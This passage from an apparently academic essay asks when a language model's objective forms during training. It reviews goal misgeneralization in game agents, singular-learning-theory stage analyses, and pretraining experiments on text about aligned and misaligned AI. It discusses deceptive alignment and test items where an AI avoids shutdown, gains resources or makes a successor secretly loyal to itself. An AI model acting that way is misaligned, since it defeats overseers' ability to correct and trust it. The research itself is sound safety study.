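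The goal of producing grammatical text could be replaced in this way. While a network knows no geography, this goal doesn't raise its loss on "The capital of Australia is", because it couldn't name the city anyway. Once other circuits can identify the city, a network that still has only the grammar goal might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, while one with the goal of accurate prediction would give it 0.8. Its loss on that word would then be 1.61 instead of 0.22. If one token in a thousand is like this, the average loss is higher by about 0.0014. According to the estimate from singular learning theory, that is hundreds of thousands of times the largest difference in loss at which a simpler solution could persist over a Pythia run.

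If later training replaces a proxy goal with a prediction goal, the conclusion is nearly the same as in the early-fixing argument. But early fixing seemed safe because the network knew too little to have an outcome goal, and that reason would no longer apply. A proxy goal starts to hurt prediction only as the network learns more about the world, so the replacement would happen when the network already has a world model. By then it could also represent an outcome goal, and the remaining obstacle would be that a network with such a goal has to predict as well as one with a prediction goal.

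A deceptively aligned model might predict text as well as a model whose goal is prediction, in which case the loss would not favour either goal. Singh and colleagues' small model implies that the solution that is faster to learn stays in such a tie, which would favour a prediction goal if it formed before situational awareness did. The grokking experiments suggest that weight decay would instead favour whichever goal needs smaller weights, but nobody has measured how large the weights for either goal need to be. Persistence may therefore matter only when goals predict equally well, and the evidence for it is stronger in that case than in general.

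Training may not remove every bad early goal, even when a different goal would give a lower loss. BERT's failure to recover from long suppression shows that a network can keep a worse strategy. A crude proxy goal might survive in the same way if much of the network had come to depend on it.

Because later training can replace early solutions, a check early in training also can't guarantee anything about the finished model. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes a hypothetical run in which a late component destroys an earlier one that had seemed stable, along with any safety property that depended on it. The post also suggests that general-purpose reasoning circuits might form late and displace large parts of the earlier network, because they handle more cases with the same number of weights. Gradient descent would favour such circuits because they improve prediction, and it would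 not remove a new aim that came with them unless that aim made the predictions worse or the weights larger. Even if an early circuit survives, the strategy it serves can change, as happened in Singh and colleagues' network, where the second layer stayed almost the same.

The loss can maintain a prediction goal only while developers keep training with it. Varma and colleagues' network lost its general method when they reduced the number of training sums, without changing the task or adding any wrong answers. Training a predictor to follow instructions is a much larger change, because it introduces new data and often a new loss. If a prediction goal lasted through pretraining only because the loss kept correcting the network, that account gives no reason to expect the goal to last afterwards.

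## Experiments that track or change an objective during training

The timing premise, that a network forms early in pretraining whatever objective it will have, has the least evidence of the four. Researchers have no reliable way to read an objective from a predictor's weights, and *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls goal formation in language models understudied. The nearest evidence comes from game-playing agents, whose goals can be inferred from where they go, and from experiments that changed the content or timing of language models' pretraining data.

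### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The agent in Hubinger's talk that learned to go right was playing CoinRun, a platform game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, but in test levels they put it somewhere else. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not.

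An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, so the number of coins it collects is weak evidence of its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained with the coin on the right got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that chose at random between running and jumping to the right. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

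The agent's goal depended heavily on the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of them, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test, and more random placement increased this further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the training coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level, and that agent then found coins in every part of the level. Location habits lasted longer in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

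Each of these agents trained on its own mix of levels from the start, so the comparison shows which goal a given mix produces. It does not show whether an agent that already had the wrong goal would lose it if the levels changed.

One agent learned to pursue keys as a goal, although they had only been a means to reward. It used keys to open chests, and only opening chests gave reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

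It isn't clear that such an agent has a single goal. Langosco and colleagues' training method uses two components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. To test whether the actor shared this preference, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An actor that shared it would have stayed at the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The two components had learned different proxies from the same training, so anyone claiming that "the objective" became fixed at some point would have to specify which component they mean.

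Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to decide whether an agent has a goal at all. They compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that it takes. On one, the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$ out of many possible ones. On the other, it is a "device" $d$ that follows a fixed set of responses without pursuing anything. With prior probabilities $\eta$ for each reward function and each device, the path has these probabilities:

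$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Goal misgeneralization is then the case where the reward is low and the agent explanation is more probable. In a small grid, after the goal had moved, a path to its old position was about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation. When the starting point moved and the path got stuck, the agent explanation had a probability of only 7%.

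This is a looser definition of an objective than the strict one, which requires a search over options. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate such a search, and an agent that runs to the right out of habit could still count as goal-directed by their measure. The calculation also quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so it would be hard to apply to a language model.

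### Goals that change as training goes on

Testing finished agents doesn't show when their goals formed. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed a simpler version of the mouse and cheese task through training. The mouse moves on an open 11-by-11 grid and gets a larger reward the sooner it reaches the cheese. The cheese is at a random position in a fraction $\alpha$ of the levels and in the top-left corner in the rest.

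With $\alpha$ at 0.6, the mouse typically went through three stages. The last column gives the average, across 25 runs, of the estimate of $\lambda$, the measure of complexity from singular learning theory.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| Corner | Takes a shortest route to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 |
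| Cheese | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 329 |

Behaviour stayed much the same for long periods and then changed quickly. A mouse in the corner stage reaches the cheese in about 57% of levels. It always succeeds when the cheese is in the corner. When the cheese is at a random position, it succeeds if the cheese is above it, to its left, or both, which is true 29% of the time. This success rate is high enough for the policy to persist for a while, but training on the levels it fails steadily pushes the policy to change.

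The mix of levels determined which goal the mouse learned last. When the cheese was always in the corner, the mouse learned only to go to the corner. When the cheese was always at a random position, the corner stages didn't appear. The penalty for delay also mattered. If the reward shrinks by 3% with every move, ten wasted moves reduce it by 26%, but if it shrinks by 1%, they reduce it by only 10%. At the 1% rate, the mouse therefore gained less from replacing its drifting with an efficient route to the corner, and it took longer to reach the corner stage. With $\alpha$ at 0.6 or 0.7, it skipped that stage and went directly from drifting to seeking the cheese.

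Elliott and colleagues prove that the trade-off between accuracy and complexity from singular learning theory also holds for an idealised form of reinforcement learning. Regret, the gap between a policy's average reward and the best possible, takes the place of loss. After $n$ episodes, a simpler policy is more probable than a better one as long as

$$\Delta\lambda > \frac{n}{\ln n}\,\Delta G$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in complexity and $\Delta G$ the difference in regret. The corner and cheese stages differ by about 203 in $\lambda$. If their regrets differed by 0.05, the better policy would take over after roughly 43,000 episodes. If they differed by 0.001, it would take about three million. A wrong goal that rarely costs the agent anything can therefore last a very long time, and one that costs nothing can last for ever. The numbers are only illustrative, because the link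 between this theory and actual gradient descent is still unproven.

Elliott and colleagues found that a later policy could use an entirely different strategy from an earlier one, contrary to the common assumption that later policies refine and add to earlier ones. If they had stopped one of the runs in the corner stage, the mouse would have been misaligned for someone who wanted it to seek cheese. Even in the cheese stage, $\lambda$ gradually fell although behaviour hardly changed, so the network was still reorganising how it represented its policy.

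This counts against the premise that the objective is fixed early, because the mouse's final goal formed last, after the mouse had learned to move efficiently and to take account of cheese on its route. But the comparison with a predictor is limited. The mouse's moves decide what happens to it next, so its reward depends directly on where it is trying to go, whereas a predictor trained with teacher forcing reads the same text whatever it predicts.

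### What a model reads about AI

Researchers can rearrange the text used to pretrain a predictor. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses singular learning theory to predict that a training example's influence on the model changes during training and peaks when the model moves from one kind of solution to another. If so, the same document could affect the model a great deal at one point in training and very little at another.

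Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about AI systems affects how it behaves when it plays one. They suspected that a model trained on many stories about scheming machines will predict that an AI assistant schemes, and will write the assistant's part that way. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, a phase they call midtraining. They trained one model on the ordinary text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI using a list of blocked terms, which flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents, and replaced it with repeats of other documents. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which other language models wrote in the form of news articles, research papers, lecture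 transcripts and science fiction. These documents show AI systems facing a high-stakes choice, and the systems behave well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

To measure the effect, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions with the help of Claude Opus 4.5. Each question offers an AI assistant one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the assistant's own values. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would always be useful for many goals. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, including both orders of the answers.

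The synthetic documents were written to match 2,671 of the questions, which were based on articles about AI safety. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
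| Misaligned AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The fall in misalignment from 45% to 9% could have come from models repeating answers they had read, since each article question had nearly 3,000 documents about similar situations. Misalignment fell just as sharply on the textbook questions, which makes that less likely. Adding documents about good behaviour worked much better than removing discussion of AI. These documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, so the model learned about both together. Documents about bad behaviour had a smaller effect, and none on the textbook questions.

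All four models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 about safety, and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, with a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The difference from pretraining had shrunk but remained. Tice and colleagues report that it also remained after further training on harmless data, but that the pretraining didn't protect models from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly more broadly.

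Two results fit poorly with the idea that whatever a model learns in pretraining lasts. The model that had read about misaligned AI was better aligned after post-training than the ordinary model, and Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. The model that had read about aligned AI became slightly less aligned during post-training, which they attribute to safety examples that concern toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception and power-seeking.

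Each question in the study has only two options, and the models were too small for longer tests in which an AI acts over many steps. Tice and colleagues could afford only one seed per model. They point to earlier work that found training stable across seeds, but the PolyPythias runs agreed only moderately in their answers to science questions, even when their accuracy was almost the same. Chance could well explain a difference of two percentage points, though probably not one of 36.

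### Early documents and late ones

That caution applies to the comparison most relevant to timing. Tice and colleagues trained further models that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining, roughly the last 9% of the run, or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. Before post-training, documents introduced later changed the model more, for better or worse. After post-training, the model trained on documents about aligned AI from the start chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that received them only at the end.

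The late models got nearly the same result from about a tenth as much synthetic text. Half a billion tokens at the end of a 550-billion-token run had a large effect, even though long pretraining can make a model less adaptable. The effect should have been small if a predictor settled early on how AI assistants behave. The late documents had an advantage, since Tice and colleagues tested the model just after it had trained on them. Midtraining also starts with a refreshed learning rate, which may make a model easier to change.

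Earlier, smaller experiments had found better results when training on human preferences started early. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences in pretraining models of about 100 million parameters. These models produced less toxic text than models that received the preferences only in fine-tuning. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), compares different amounts of conditional training, which labels each passage as good or bad using an automatic score and then prompts the finished model for good text. On prompts designed to provoke bad answers, models trained this way throughout always did better than models trained this way for only the last 330 million tokens, and tended to do better than models trained this way for the last 1.6 billion.

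Models that started earlier also saw more marked text, so these results don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate timing by varying only the starting point. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Every model began with text that excluded harmful content, and the researchers added reworked versions of the harmful text immediately, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. One kind of rewriting kept the information but explained why it was dangerous. Another turned the worst passages into requests followed by refusals. In some runs they also inserted a marker at random positions in harmful passages, so that the model learned to predict the marker when text turned harmful.

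The best starting point depended on how text was generated from the finished model. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the safest models straight after pretraining, and never starting gave the least safe. After further training on mathematics problems, starting at about 20% worked best. A second generation method kept ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discarded the half most likely to be followed by the harm marker. With this method, models that had seen the markers from the beginning were usually the safest, probably because they had learned the link between marker and harm more thoroughly. But when an attacker optimised strings of characters to make the model comply with harmful requests, models with a start after 20% or 60% resisted better under this method. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference to resistance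 against these attacks.

Early starts also made it easier for a probe on the model's last layer to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. The model with the clearest internal distinction was therefore not always the safest in use, which is another reason to be careful about inferring a model's behavior from its representations.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models that started earlier also saw more reworked text, but they argue that timing must matter in some way because more reworked text did not consistently make models safer. They suggest that a model that first learns general language and facts can build safety on stable representations, while one that starts too early may learn shallow rules. They have not tested this explanation.

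If a model's character became fixed when it knew little more than word statistics, starting early should have worked best in every comparison. But none of these experiments isolates that period. In Sam and colleagues' run, the 20% mark is 120 billion tokens, and Pythia-6.9B had moved beyond short word sequences long before that many. The models that received special text from the first token also kept receiving it until the end. A cleaner test would put the documents only in the first billion tokens or so, train normally afterward, and check whether the finished model differed from one trained without them.

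### Whether feedback only selects a prediction

A character that a predictor has learned from its pretraining text may persist through post-training. Developers often finish a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model learns to score answers as people would, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One possible explanation for the persistence is what Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, that the result is still a predictor but now predicts text that meets a certain condition, roughly "what a helpful assistant would write here", instead of text in general. On this view, feedback does what a carefully chosen prompt does, except that the condition is stored in the weights.

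The mathematics shows why this is plausible. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that the pretrained model gives to an answer $x$, $\pi(x)$ the probability after training, and $r(x)$ the answer's score. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, so that training maximises

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

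$$\pi(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

in which $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the score as the evidence.

Suppose the pretrained model answers a rude customer with an insult 60% of the time, a curt reply 30% of the time and a kind one 10% of the time, and that these answers score 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta$ at 1, training changes the probabilities to 28%, 38% and 34%. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the kind answer reaches 95%. In both cases training only reweights answers the model could already give, so an answer with zero probability under the pretrained model would never appear.

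The formula describes the outputs of an ideal result, and different mechanisms could produce the same outputs. Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. If training is highly path-dependent, gradient descent could repurpose the predictor's machinery for modelling people's planning to choose the model's own outputs, a danger they see in reinforcement learning generally. If training is not very path-dependent, the danger is that the condition RLHF imposes may be long and subtle. A prompt supplies such a condition directly, but an RLHF model has to store it. A deceptive agent with a simple goal could work out the condition whenever it needed it, without storing it.

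They consider the hypothesis substantially more likely if path dependence is high. The main argument for it is that feedback training starts from a model that is already a predictor, and the starting point matters more when the result depends on the course of training. High path dependence would also make it more effective to mix ordinary pretraining text into the feedback stage, or to penalise departures from the pretrained model, so that the model has to stay capable of general prediction.

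This is in tension with their argument that pretraining produces a harmless predictor in the first place. That argument relies on a prediction goal being simple to specify, and it is strongest when the order of training doesn't matter, whereas the argument that the goal then survives RLHF is strongest when the order does matter. Both could hold if pretraining and RLHF differ in how path-dependent they are, or if training is moderately path-dependent, but anyone who relies on both should explain why they hold together. The hypothesis requires only that the prediction goal be in place when pretraining ends, not that it form early.

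The formula also roughly explains why the differences Tice and colleagues found survived post-training. If post-training halves the odds of a misaligned answer in every model, a model that starts at 45% falls to 29% and one that starts at 9% falls to under 5%, so the gap narrows but doesn't close. Their models didn't quite behave like this, because the better one got slightly worse. Their post-training also combined imitation of conversations with preference training instead of using RLHF. The results loosely fit the hypothesis and don't rule out the alternatives.

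Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop a related view in *The Persona Selection Model*, using evidence from models' behaviour, generalization and internals. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Talking to a chatbot is then roughly like talking to a character in a story the model is writing. They recommend adding positive portrayals of AI to the training text, as Tice and colleagues did. *The Persona Selection Model* leaves open how much of a model this explains, including whether something outside the Assistant character could have aims of its own.

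### The assistant's behaviour and the predictor's objective

The evidence from language models is limited because training can change the character a model predicts for an AI assistant without changing the model's objective. Tice and colleagues describe their test as a measure of how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. Suppose two models both have the sole goal of prediction, but one has read stories in which AI systems accept being switched off and the other has read stories in which they resist. Asked what an AI assistant does when someone tries to switch it off, they will give opposite answers, and each answer will be a good prediction of the kind of text that model learned from.

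The reverse is possible too, since a deceptive predictor could write the same lines for the assistant as one with a prediction goal. A fall in misalignment scores from 45% to 9% therefore shows that pretraining text changes a predicted character, that the change can come late, and that much of it survives post-training. The fall would be the same whether the predictor had a prediction goal, a proxy goal or no objective. *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an online post, applies the persona account to three alignment techniques and makes a similar point about post-training. How well each technique works depends on how much of a model's behaviour its character explains, which the persona account doesn't settle.

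A change in the character can still matter for safety, because people will use the assistant rather than the bare predictor. Tice and colleagues also hope that a model that enters post-training with good expectations about AI will be less likely to form a bad goal early in that stage and then protect it by pretending to be aligned. This claim is about when objectives form during post-training, and they leave it for future work.

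The game experiments measure something closer to an objective, because the agent's own actions show what it pursues. But they depend on separating two possible goals, a method that works badly on a predictor. Langosco and colleagues could separate the coin from the right-hand wall by moving the coin. For a predictor, researchers need text on which two objectives lead to different predictions. Such text exists for a proxy goal like grammar, where researchers could give successive checkpoints sentences in which a writer makes a predictable grammatical mistake, and see when the models stop correcting it. But a model that corrects the mistake at step 1,000 may not have learned to recognise careless writers yet. To establish that it is pursuing grammatical text, researchers would have to show that the checkpoint already represents the mistake as likely and predicts the grammatical word anyway.
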